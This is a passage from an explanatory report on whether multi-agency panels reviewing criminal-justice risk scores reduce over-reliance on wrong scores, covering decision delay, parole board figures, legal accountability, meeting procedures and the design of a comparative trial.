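A panel that recognises a wrong score can still fail the person being assessed if it takes a month to act, or if nobody has to answer for what it decides. Premise 5 is that neither problem cancels out the gain from group review. The group experiments can't test this, because participants had to give an answer in every case. Studies of emergencies and figures from parole boards suggest that involving several agencies adds reasons to wait, but they don't show that panels are slower than single officers. The evidence on responsibility is mostly legal argument, and it supports panels only where one identifiable person or body still makes the decision.

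### Why people put decisions off

Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a choice more often when attractive options conflict. They asked students to imagine a shop selling a popular CD player at a bargain price, and about a third said they would wait before buying. When the shop also offered a better player at a higher price, nearly half said they would wait, although the first offer had not changed. A low risk score next to a neighbour's report of threats creates a somewhat similar conflict, and a panel will probably hear of more such conflicts than an officer who reads one file.

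Fear of regret is another cause. In a 2003 review, the psychologist Christopher Anderson treated postponing a choice and sticking with the status quo as related ways of avoiding a decision, and traced both partly to the wish to avoid unpleasant feelings afterwards. *Factors that affect command decision making*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, applies the same idea to emergency commanders, who may wait for more information when uncertain and avoid deciding when they fear losses.

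Researchers who study police and emergency commanders also describe *decision inertia*, in which someone keeps working on a decision without getting anywhere, rather than setting it aside as they would if they deferred it. This could easily look like diligence to an observer. *Decision inertia in critical incidents* describes people who repeatedly assess the situation, think up options and compare them until the chance to act has gone, even though no further useful information is available.

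For *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison interviewed 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders, each about a difficult decision from their own career. The commanders wanted to save lives but also to avoid causing harm, and they went back and forth over what might go wrong if they acted and if they didn't. They said that experience and their responsibility as commander gave them the confidence to act. The interviews rely on experienced people's memories of incidents they chose themselves, so they can't show how common this inertia is. They do raise the question of whether panels would find it harder to act, since perhaps nobody on a panel feels a commander's responsibility.

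### An air disaster with 14 agencies

In *Decision inertia*, Alison, Power and colleagues studied a two-day exercise in which 194 people from 14 agencies responded to a simulated collision of two aeroplanes over a city. One aeroplane hit a block of flats and the other a power station. Each agency's staff worked in a separate room, and the agencies' senior commanders shared another. Participants sent typed messages between rooms, marking each as a request for information, a decision or an action.

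Each agency sent an average of 68 messages about its own affairs and 33 involving another agency. Requests for information outnumbered decisions by almost two to one and actions by more than three to one. Five outside experts then identified six issues that several agencies needed to settle together.

| Issue | Deadline? | Agencies needed | Clear direction from senior commanders? | Messages involving another agency |
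|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources | No | 5 | No | 8 of 42 (19%) |
| Sorting casualties | No | 3 | No | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Failed phone and radio channels | Yes | 4 | No | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Evacuation | Yes | 4 | No | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Siting a reception centre | No | 2 | Yes | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Handing control to the local authority | No | 2 | Yes | 14 of 18 (78%) |

Alison and colleagues conclude that inertia set in when an issue had no deadline, involved more than two agencies and lacked clear direction. On the first two issues, which had all three features, agencies mostly asked for information about themselves and failed to coordinate.

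The evidence for this is thin. With only six issues, the correlations between the number of problems and the number of messages weren't statistically significant. The issues that needed more than two agencies were the same ones that lacked direction, so the exercise can't show which mattered. A missing deadline doesn't seem to be enough to cause inertia, since the handover had none and went best. Alison and colleagues also counted messages rather than measuring how long people took to decide, and their count excluded conversations inside the rooms.

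The senior commanders sat together, as panel members do, but gave clear direction on only two of the six issues, so bringing the right people together evidently doesn't guarantee a decision on each issue.

### How a panel could shorten the wait or lengthen it

A panel has some advantages over an officer who works alone. An officer who needs to know whether a man still has a tenancy may wait a week for an email, but at a panel meeting can ask a housing officer and get an answer in a minute. Panel members also share the blame if a decision goes wrong, which should weaken one motive for avoiding decisions. And people have to be ready by the date of the meeting.

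Each of these advantages has a drawback. The person with the answer may not attend the meeting. When members share the blame, each may feel less responsible for getting a decision made, much as people who share a checking task tend to check less. Setting a meeting date speeds up the cases on the agenda but delays any that arrive just too late to be included.

If a panel meets every four weeks, a new case waits two weeks on average for its first meeting, and each adjournment adds four more. If the panel adjourns a quarter of its cases each time they come up, the average wait for a decision is 2 + 4 × (0.25 ÷ 0.75), or about 3.3 weeks, but one case in 16 is adjourned at least twice and waits more than eight weeks. If the panel adjourns half its cases each time, the average rises to six weeks.

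Members may also have different goals. CREST researchers found that two goals in the joint decision model used by British emergency services, saving life and reducing harm, can compete and cause inertia. They suggest that agencies tell each other their priorities but make their own decisions. A MARAC already works partly like this, since the police can arrest a man and the housing service can move a family before members agree on everything.

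A score could end some of these delays by giving undecided members something to settle on. According to *Delayed Decisions in Policing*, a Police In-Service Training podcast, the researcher Brandon May found that police officers do decide when someone offers them a "least worst" option. But the COMPAS experiment suggests that groups use a score as a tiebreaker whether or not it is right. Using scores to reduce delay may therefore increase deference to them.

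### What parole boards report

The best available figures on delay concern parole. Cecilia French, chief executive of the Parole Board for England and Wales, told British MPs that the main reasons for adjournments are poor or incomplete dossiers, people not complying with the board's instructions, and witnesses not attending (Justice Committee, *Work of the Parole Board*, 2025). Some dossiers run to 2,000 pages.

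The board uses "defer" to mean sending a case to a new panel, which has to start again. It prefers to adjourn, which also postpones the decision but wastes less work because the case stays with the same panel.

In 2021/22 the Parole Board held 8,834 oral hearings and concluded 6,336, or 72 for every 100 it held. Some of the other 28 may have been held near the end of the year and concluded in the next, but a gap that large suggests that many cases need more than one hearing. Ireland's Parole Board (2026) considered 81 applications at 15 meetings in 2025 and issued 55 final decisions by the end of the year. Some of the remaining applications may likewise have been considered too late in the year to be decided in it. At that rate of meetings, a case that misses one waits about three and a half weeks for the next.

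A fixed date for decisions can work. Tribunals Ontario's *Ontario Parole Board Key Performance Indicators* shows that the board issued 99% or 100% of its decisions by the date the prisoner became eligible for parole. These figures measure only punctuality, which a board could achieve by refusing parole whenever information was missing.

None of these figures distinguishes useful delay from avoidance. Waiting is useful if the missing information could change the decision and its benefit outweighs the harm of waiting. For example, a panel is ready to release ten prisoners but first asks for a report on each. The reports take four weeks and lead the panel to keep one of them in prison. The other nine have together spent 36 extra weeks in prison, which may be justified if the tenth prisoner was dangerous. But if the panel would have released all ten whatever the reports contained, it would only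 have been putting off the decision.

Panels need evidence, so French's three reasons all sound like reasons for useful delay, but a panel that is reluctant to decide can nearly always find something missing from 2,000 pages. It also has a reason to look for gaps because, according to French, a committee reviews the decision whenever someone the board released is convicted of a serious further offence. Needless refusals stay hidden and never prompt such a review.

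Delay also harms different people depending on the decision. An adjourned parole hearing keeps a prisoner in custody, while a postponed MARAC may leave a victim at home without protection unless the agencies act in the meantime. Even if panels and officers postponed decisions equally often, the harm could be quite different.

### The duty to exercise discretion

When Parliament gives an official the power to decide, the official must use it. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) describe two ways British officials can break this rule. An official *fetters* a discretion by following a policy without considering the case at hand, and improperly *delegates* it by letting an outsider decide when the law doesn't allow this. Zerilli and colleagues think that unthinking reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaks these principles. They found that this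 problem had not become a major legal concern in any of the six other countries they looked at, so courts have had little occasion to say how much reliance is too much.

A panel helps to satisfy the duty if its members consider whether the score fits the case. But the panel can break the rule by adopting the score without thought, and the official who holds the power can break it again by adopting the panel's advice in the same way. If the law gave the decision to a custody officer, five colleagues can't lawfully take it over just because they outnumber the officer.

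The legal duty to decide each case independently can conflict with some of the research on accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that people be "effectively barred" from interfering with a system that clearly performs better than they do. An official can follow that advice and still decide independently only if estimating the risk is separate from deciding the case. For example, the official might have to accept the score as the estimate of risk but remain free to decide whether that risk justifies detention.

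Yeung and Harkens (2023) point out in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools* that officials must base their decisions on considerations that the law treats as relevant. This is a problem for Durham's HART tool because it was trained on arrests, and police arrest some people who have committed no offence and never arrest many who have. A panel may discuss the score carefully without realising that it predicts arrest rather than offending.

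Yeung and Harkens also argue that deliberately designing HART to favour false positives over false negatives violates the presumption of innocence. This is debatable, since HART helped to select people for a rehabilitation programme and did not decide guilt. Either way, this choice was built into the score before any officer or panel saw it.

The London police's Gangs Matrix shows how a score can make it unclear which agency is responsible for a judgement. The Matrix listed people whom the police or partner agencies, such as councils and schools, had identified as possible gang members, and gave each a "harm score" based partly on the partners' assessments. If those partners later sat on a panel that discussed the same person, they could mistake the score for independent confirmation of their own opinion. The UK's data protection regulator found that the police had broken the law, partly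 because they shared data with partners without proper controls.

### Who decides, and whom can the person challenge?

Under English parole law, a panel can decide to direct a prisoner's release, but it can only recommend a move to an open prison, and the Justice Secretary may reject that advice. A prisoner therefore has to challenge the panel over a refusal of release and the minister over a refusal of a move, even though the same panel may have considered both at the same hearing.

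When the panel decides, the ways to challenge its decision are fairly clear. Within 21 days, the prisoner or the minister can ask for reconsideration on the ground that the decision was irrational, contained a legal error or followed the wrong procedure. Either can also ask the board to set the decision aside, for example because of new information, or go to court. French told the Justice Committee that the board received 257 applications for reconsideration in 2024/25 and granted 54. The outcome changed in ten cases, about 4% of the applications. This low rate could mean most decisions were sound, or that the grounds are narrow. A score that turns out to be wrong isn't a ground in itself. Victims aren't parties, so they have to ask the minister to apply.

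Most multi-agency panels have nothing like this. Someone whom a panel labels high risk may notice only the results, such as more police visits, and each agency can truthfully say that it acted on what the others told it. Yeung and Harkens argue that people should be able to contest an algorithm's recommendation if it seriously affects them, even when a person makes the final decision. The data protection law they discuss gives a right to contest only fully automated decisions. Adding a panel that does little more than approve the score could therefore take away a legal protection. European and British regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance that human involvement must be meaningful, not token.

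Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes how an agency can shift blame to others when something goes wrong. Police in North Dakota had a Tennessee woman arrested for bank fraud after a face recognition program matched her picture. She spent five months in jail, although she could prove she had been in Tennessee when the fraud took place. The police admitted "a few errors", among them relying on a "partner agency" and its AI tools. No panel was involved, but multi-agency work gives each agency many more partners to blame.

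### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's first objection is that people can't provide this oversight. They follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and explaining the algorithm to them does little to help them tell the two apart.

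Green's second objection, which follows from the first, is that requiring oversight that doesn't work makes a poor tool look safe. His main example is the *Loomis* case, in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, in which case it has to be good enough for that purpose.

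Oversight also moves blame downwards. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, though he himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that responsibility lay mainly with those who had chosen to buy and use the system.

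A case panel is human oversight in Green's sense, since its members judge individual scores as they arrive. It may give even more false assurance than a single officer. The Catalan judge who took an unchanged RisCanvi level as the considered view of a whole team was making roughly this mistake. Blame could also become harder to place, because a police chief can point to a detective but not so easily to "the meeting". (In the COMPAS experiment, groups showed no sign of shifting blame onto the score, but they were strangers with 40 cents at stake.)

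Green's first objection is broader than the evidence on risk scores supports. The judge in Dane County seems to have done better than the tool, and children in Colorado came to less harm when screening teams had a score, even though the teams often departed from it. Green acknowledges the study of call screeners who resisted faulty scores but treats it as an exception. The objection about blame is harder to answer, because it would hold even if oversight worked well.

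Green would replace human oversight with a requirement that agencies justify a tool in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they use it. A police force that proposed a panel as its safeguard would struggle to show that the panel works, because the one direct comparison of groups with individuals reading the same risk scores found that groups followed wrong scores more often.

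### What a record of the discussion adds

The best argument for panels, in reply to Green, is that people in a meeting have to speak. An officer working alone can accept a score in silence and write a reason afterwards, but panel members who disagree have to give each other reasons, which somebody can write down. In Douglas County, word-for-word transcripts exposed the teams' misreading of middling scores. Nobody could have found that mistake in a file that recorded only the score and the decision.

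Ordinary minutes may reveal much less. If they state only that "the panel considered the score and agreed that the risk was high", readers can't tell whether the panel argued carefully or spent two minutes on a formality. The Parole Board has had a similar problem. French said that its published summaries had been useful but had become "a bit anodyne", and the Parole Board plans to pilot publishing full decisions, with private details removed, between 2026 and 2028. That would let outsiders examine a panel's final reasons, though not necessarily its disagreements.

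Recording may also lead panels to avoid decisions. Zerilli and colleagues report some evidence that people who must answer for their decisions rely less blindly on algorithms. But Alison and colleagues cite research in which people who expected criticism or feedback were more inclined to avoid choosing. A panel that knows its words may come up at an inquest could examine the score more carefully, or it could ask for another report and adjourn.

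A record of a panel meeting covers only what happened there. It can show that a probation officer ignored a relevant fact or that the chair cut off a nurse, but not why the agency bought the tool, who decided which errors mattered most, or whether anybody tested it on local cases. The people responsible for those choices seldom attend the meeting, so a force that published its panels' full discussions would still need to explain those choices to the public separately.

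## Running a panel meeting and testing whether it works

A panel's chair can decide when members see the risk score, who speaks first and what goes into the minutes. Researchers have tested the timing of the score fairly well and the other choices much less, nearly always with lay people working online. Nobody seems to have run the most important trial, which would compare a carefully run panel with a single officer on the same cases.

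### Judging the case before seeing the score

The best test of when to show the score is in Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They asked 1,156 online participants to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Each participant judged 40 defendants. Some never saw a score, some saw it with the case, and some saw it only after writing down their own estimate, which they could then revise.

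Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the estimated probability that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested, and *y* is 1 if either happened and 0 if neither did. An estimate of 70% therefore scores 0.91 if *y* is 1 and 0.51 if *y* is 0.

| | Average grade | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0% |
| Score shown with the case | 0.774 | 46% |
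| Own estimate first, then the score | 0.782 | 60% |
| The score by itself | 0.803 | 100% |

The advantage of writing first is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). Writing first had a more striking effect on racial differences in the ratings. Relative to the score, participants tended to rate black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. The difference was 2.3 percentage points when they saw the score immediately and 0.6 when they wrote first.

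Participants did not rely more on the scores that turned out to be more accurate in any version of the bail task, including when they wrote first. Accuracy was higher in the versions where participants matched the score more often, so this experiment gives no reason to expect that writing first reduces deference. Another group learned each defendant's outcome right after judging the case but did barely better than people with no score. Individual feedback had helped pairs who monitored machines, but these participants reacted to yes-or-no outcomes by guessing 0% or 100% more often.

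Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured over-reliance directly. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. With these obstacles, people followed 48% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64% without them.

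People without any AI still did much better on those items, getting 49% right, compared with 27% for people who faced an obstacle and 8% for people who used the AI without one. The obstacles therefore recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the obstacles (57% and 56%), which implies that they lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from one another, so the result doesn't favour writing over a simple pause. Participants also tended to dislike the versions that protected them best.

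If a chair can't get written judgements, presenting the background before the score still helps. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), participants estimated quantities after reading some background and seeing a suggested number. Those who read the background first moved 68% of the way from the suggested number to the true answer on average, compared with 51% for those who saw the number first. The child protection teams in Colorado already heard the allegation before the score.

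Making a judgement before seeing an AI's advice gives even experts limited protection against automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessment first, then moved about halfway towards the AI's advice on average, whether or not this improved their answer. They moved further when short of time.

If five members each write for three minutes, the step takes 15 minutes of staff time per case. It may also make them stubborn, like the pairs who planned trips and rejected much of the AI's correct advice.

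### Separate ratings and assigned disagreement

Two established procedures keep members' judgements separate for longer. In the Delphi method, members send anonymous estimates and reasons to a coordinator, who returns a summary so that they can revise their estimates, usually over several rounds. In the nominal group method, members sit together but write down their points in silence. They then take turns presenting one point at a time, before discussing the points together and voting in private.

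Delphi makes it easier for a junior nurse to disagree with a police superintendent, but it takes days and can hide that a claim about a tenancy came from the housing officer. The nominal group method needs only one meeting and shows who made each claim, so it seems the better choice for most case panels. Neither method seems to have been properly tested with risk scores. The evidence for them comes mostly from experiments in which groups decided better when they shared facts before preferences, and from the Dutch hospital where staff rated patients separately before agreeing on a rating.

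The private vote may matter as much as the silence, because a panel that can decide by majority has less need to use the score as a tiebreaker.

Chiang et al. (2024) used this kind of procedure to test a chatbot that played devil's advocate. Members of 120 small groups each predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, saw a prediction from a model called RiskComp, discussed the case and voted. In most groups, the chatbot argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the initial majority view. In some of these groups it commented only at the start, and in others it kept responding.

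Only the chatbot that kept arguing against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers made 12 comparisons (four kinds of chatbot against ordinary discussion, on three measures), and one such result could easily be due to chance. None of the chatbots significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions. However, each group saw only about three or four wrong predictions, and each arm had at most 28 groups, so I estimate that the experiment could reliably detect only a fall of roughly 20 percentage points or more.

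The chatbot that improved accuracy also made discussions longer, and some groups tired of its repeated objections. Members of groups with this chatbot rated their teammates' contributions as less useful than members of groups without a chatbot did.

A colleague can play the part instead. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites earlier research in which assigned dissent encouraged discussion but seemed inauthentic and could make the group less accepting of the dissenter. Rotating the role might help. In the paper's own experiment, a chatbot played the role in groups with unequal power. One junior member was relieved: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another doubted that the chatbot was worth the effort if the decision came out the same.

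Panels may also overcorrect. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. A chair might therefore ask for a counter-argument only when everyone has agreed quickly, and have the advocate argue against the panel's conclusion, whether or not it matches the score.

### Explaining the score

Green and Chen also gave some participants a list of the facts that had raised or lowered each score. These participants made no better estimates than those who saw the score alone.

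*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from simulated parole decisions, but the study's design makes the main result hard to trust. Each of 48 lay participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. Half the recommendations were wrong, and the charts were randomly generated. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 59% of the time without the chart and 57% with it, which is not a significant difference. They found the version with the chart harder to use.

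The headline result is that decisions became fairer, but most or all of the improvement appears to come from the growing number of decisions. The average gap in a participant's accuracy between black and white candidates fell from 27 points to 17, and then to 11 with the chart. The number of decisions doubled at each step, and smaller samples produce bigger gaps by chance. Someone with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time will show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32, counting gaps in either direction. The reported fall is close to this pattern, although Daish and colleagues write that a simulation had ruled out a problem of this kind.

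A short list of what the score leaves out would probably help a panel more than either kind of explanation. The Colorado teams seem to have benefited from knowing what their score left out. Each tool needs only one list, updated when the tool changes.

### Hearing what only one member knows

Members of a multi-agency panel have different information, but they may not share it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, choosing the best of three job candidates. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model that didn't know the answer summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when a consensus formed too quickly. These groups chose the right candidate 57% of the time, compared with 33% for groups without help.

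A choice counted as right only if all three members made it, and the groups with help were also much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect more agreement rather than better information. Between them, the members held six private facts about the best candidate, but they mentioned an average of only 1.7 without help and 2.3 when the model addressed the whole group.

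A human chair can do the same three things, though the experiment doesn't show how well, or which of the three helped. The most direct method is to ask each service by name what it knows that isn't in the shared file. This takes a minute or two per member in the meeting, but members need much longer beforehand to search their records properly.

### Reasons for following as well as overriding

Many agencies ask for a written reason only when staff override a score. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a mathematical model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* to show how such a rule can distort decisions. A judge who wants to minimise expected harm should release anyone whose chance of reoffending is at most *D*/(*D* + *R*), where *D* is the harm of detaining someone needlessly and *R* is the harm of releasing someone who reoffends. If a new offence is three times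 as harmful as a needless detention, the limit is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

Now suppose the judge also expects a personal penalty Δ if someone released against the recommendation reoffends. The limit becomes *D*/(*D* + *R* + Δ). If Δ is 2, this is 1/6, or about 17%. After considering all the evidence, including the score, the judge may put a man's risk at 20% and still detain him, because a mistaken release would bring a greater penalty if it went against the recommendation than if it followed it.

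This is a theory about incentives, and no trial seems to have tested the obvious remedy, which is to require a reason for following the score as well as for overriding it. The reason should refer to the case, for instance "no service knows of any contact with the victim since March". Staff would then have similar paperwork either way, but they would still risk more blame for overriding the score, since an inquiry after an assault will examine overrides more closely. Regularly reviewing a random sample of decisions that followed the score would do more to even out the blame. Writing the reasons would take a few minutes per case, the reviews would take additional time, and staff may start copying standard phrases.

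McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that a tool should sometimes withhold its recommendation when its prediction is least certain. A panel would lose some information, but it couldn't treat a middling score as the final decision.

### Which cases merit a panel

Suppose that each of five members spends 10 minutes preparing and 15 minutes in the meeting, while an officer working alone would spend 20 minutes in total. The panel then costs an extra 105 minutes of staff time per case. If a third of the scores are wrong, and the panel follows 10 percentage points fewer of them than the officer would, it corrects one additional score in every 30 cases, at a cost of about 52 hours. If the agency can pick out cases where half the scores are wrong, the cost falls to 35 hours. (These invented figures leave out any correct scores that the panel wrongly rejects.)

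That may be worthwhile to prevent a serious assault, but not to correct someone's reporting schedule. A panel makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, when several services probably know something the score leaves out, and when the person at risk will be safe until the meeting. One careful person can check whether the convictions are correct, and an urgent case needs an officer who can phone a colleague instead of waiting for a meeting.

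It is natural to refer a case to the panel when the score differs from an officer's earlier written judgement. This rule won't catch cases where both are wrong in the same way, so the panel should also see a small random sample of the other cases, including people with low scores.

### An invented case

Mark is 34 and on probation for assaulting his former partner, Anna. He is barred from the district where she lives, and he has asked the probation service to lift this restriction. The risk tool estimates a 12% chance that he will commit a violent offence within two years, which counts as low. It uses his age, arrests and convictions, all of which are correct. But Anna's neighbours have told the housing service three times in the past month that Mark was waiting outside her building, and nobody has called the police.

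The complaints should raise the estimate a good deal. Suppose this behaviour is five times as common among men who go on to commit violence as among men with similar records who don't. The odds rise from 12:88 to 60:88, which is a risk of about 41%. The panel's policy is to keep the restriction if the risk is above 30%.

| Stage | How the panel could catch the error | How the error could survive |
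|---|---|---|
| Referral | The probation officer writes that Mark talks about Anna constantly, and refers him because the score is low | The officer sees "low" first and approves the request |
| Preparation | Each member searches their own records and writes an estimate before seeing the score | The housing officer searches for Mark's name, but the complaints are under Anna's address |
| Sharing facts | The chair asks each service what it knows, and the housing officer describes the complaints | The housing officer is absent or thinks the complaints are too minor to mention |
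| Second estimates | Members privately revise their estimates to about 40% | The chair just averages the first estimates |
| Seeing the score | The chair asks whether the tool knew about the complaints | Members split the difference between their estimate and the score |
| Record | The minutes give the complaints as the reason for departing from the score | The minutes record only that the panel "considered the score" |

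The panel is most likely to catch the error when members share facts. The tool's inputs are all correct, so checking them wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would an explanation of how the tool weighted them.

If members averaged their estimates before discussing them, the panel would lose most of what the housing officer knows. If the first estimates are 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and the housing officer's 50%, the average is 22%, and the panel lifts the restriction. The panel can make the same error even after a good discussion. If members at 40% then see the score of 12% and move halfway towards it, as the pathology experts did, they end up at 26%, which is also below the limit. The score shouldn't get that much weight by then, because it describes men with Mark's record in general and the panel has learned something about Mark in particular. Members would do better to start from 12% and ask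 how far the complaints should move it.

A devil's advocate could help at the last moment by asking what would have to be true for the low score to be right. Perhaps the neighbours mistook someone else for Mark. Somebody can check that before the restriction ends, and leaving it in place meanwhile would restrict him for only a few more days.

### Designing the missing trial

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that researchers still know little about how judges respond to advice from AI, or how their responses vary between people and settings. There is even less evidence comparing panels with individuals. A trial could compare them by randomly assigning working police, probation, housing and health staff to four arms.

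| | Score shown with the file | Score shown after a written judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Single officer | Arm A | Arm B |
| Panel of five | Arm C | Arm D |

The trial should use closed cases from another region, so that staff don't recognise them and bad decisions harm nobody. The cases must also involve people who were free long enough to reoffend, so the results wouldn't cover the people courts consider most dangerous.

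Researchers would split each file by service, giving the housing member the tenancy records and the nurse the medical notes. The single officer would get the police file and could ask for the others, as in ordinary work. A panel might then do better simply because it had more information. Researchers can use Arm D to check this by averaging the members' written judgements to see how well the same five people would have done without a meeting.

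Some of the wrong scores would be real ones that later events contradicted. Researchers would create the rest, for instance by calculating a score from another person's convictions. They should analyse the two kinds separately, because a miscalculated score is easier to spot. Participants need to know that some scores are wrong, but not how many. If a third are wrong, the tool will be about as accurate as COMPAS was in Broward County.

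*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) provides a useful template for recording decisions. Participants gave a prediction and their confidence in it, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. In arms B and D, these records would show reliance in the strict sense, since researchers could see who changed their answer. For arms A and C, researchers could estimate what people would have thought without the score from the first judgements on the same cases in arms B and D.

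### How many decisions the trial needs

In the COMPAS experiment, people working alone followed 53% of wrong scores. Suppose that the trial should be able to detect a fall to 43%. The number of wrong-score decisions needed in each arm is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.53 and *p*₂ is 0.43. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. So *n* = 7.85 × (0.249 + 0.245) / 0.01, or about 390.

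This assumes that the decisions are independent, but decisions from the same panel will resemble each other because some panels trust the scores more than others. If each panel judges *m* wrong-score cases and the correlation between its decisions is ρ, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many decisions. With 20 cases per panel and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the number of decisions needed to about 760.

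The last column below assumes that a third of all scores are wrong and that each case takes 15 minutes.

| Wrong-score cases per panel | Wrong-score decisions per arm | Panels per arm | Meeting time for each panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 470 | 94 | 3¾ hours |
| 10 | 570 | 57 | 7½ hours |
| 20 | 760 | 38 | 15 hours |
| 40 | 1,160 | 29 | 30 hours |

With 20 cases per panel, the study would need 38 panels in each panel arm, or 380 people in all, plus 76 officers for the other two arms if officers' decisions are as correlated as panels' decisions. Fewer cases per panel would reduce total staff time but require more people. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. If it were 0.10, each panel arm would need 57 panels, so a pilot study should measure the correlation first.

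These numbers are enough to compare any two arms. Testing whether writing first helps panels more than it helps officers means comparing two differences, and detecting a 10-point gap between them would take roughly twice as many decisions in every arm.

### What to measure

The researchers should specify in advance that over-reliance is the main outcome. The other outcomes are mainly for measuring the drawbacks of any reduction in over-reliance.

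- **Under-reliance.** A procedure that makes people reject all scores more often would look excellent if the trial counted only wrong ones.
- **Accuracy.** Researchers can grade probability estimates as Green and Chen did and also count correct yes-or-no forecasts. They should record the decision as well. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that showing people a score may shift policy in unexpected and unjust ways.
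- **Group disparities.** Staff at the child abuse hotline with the faulty scores made decisions with much smaller disparities than the tool would have made alone, according to The Talking Machines, a podcast's website. A panel could narrow or widen such gaps. To avoid the problem in the parole study, every arm should judge the same number of people from each group, and the analysis should keep track of which group each gap favours. The trial will probably be too small to detect modest changes.
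- **Delay.** Participants should be able to adjourn a case and say what information they want. The researchers can then check whether it was in another service's folder. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) gives a reason to count these adjournments separately in each arm, since a score might reduce them even when it is wrong.
- **Cost.** This means all staff time, including preparation, and not just the length of the meeting.

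The comparison between arms B and D may matter most to an agency with a tight budget. If officers who write a judgement first follow wrong scores no more often than panels that do the same, the agency can keep the form and hold meetings only for cases where another service knows something the officer doesn't.
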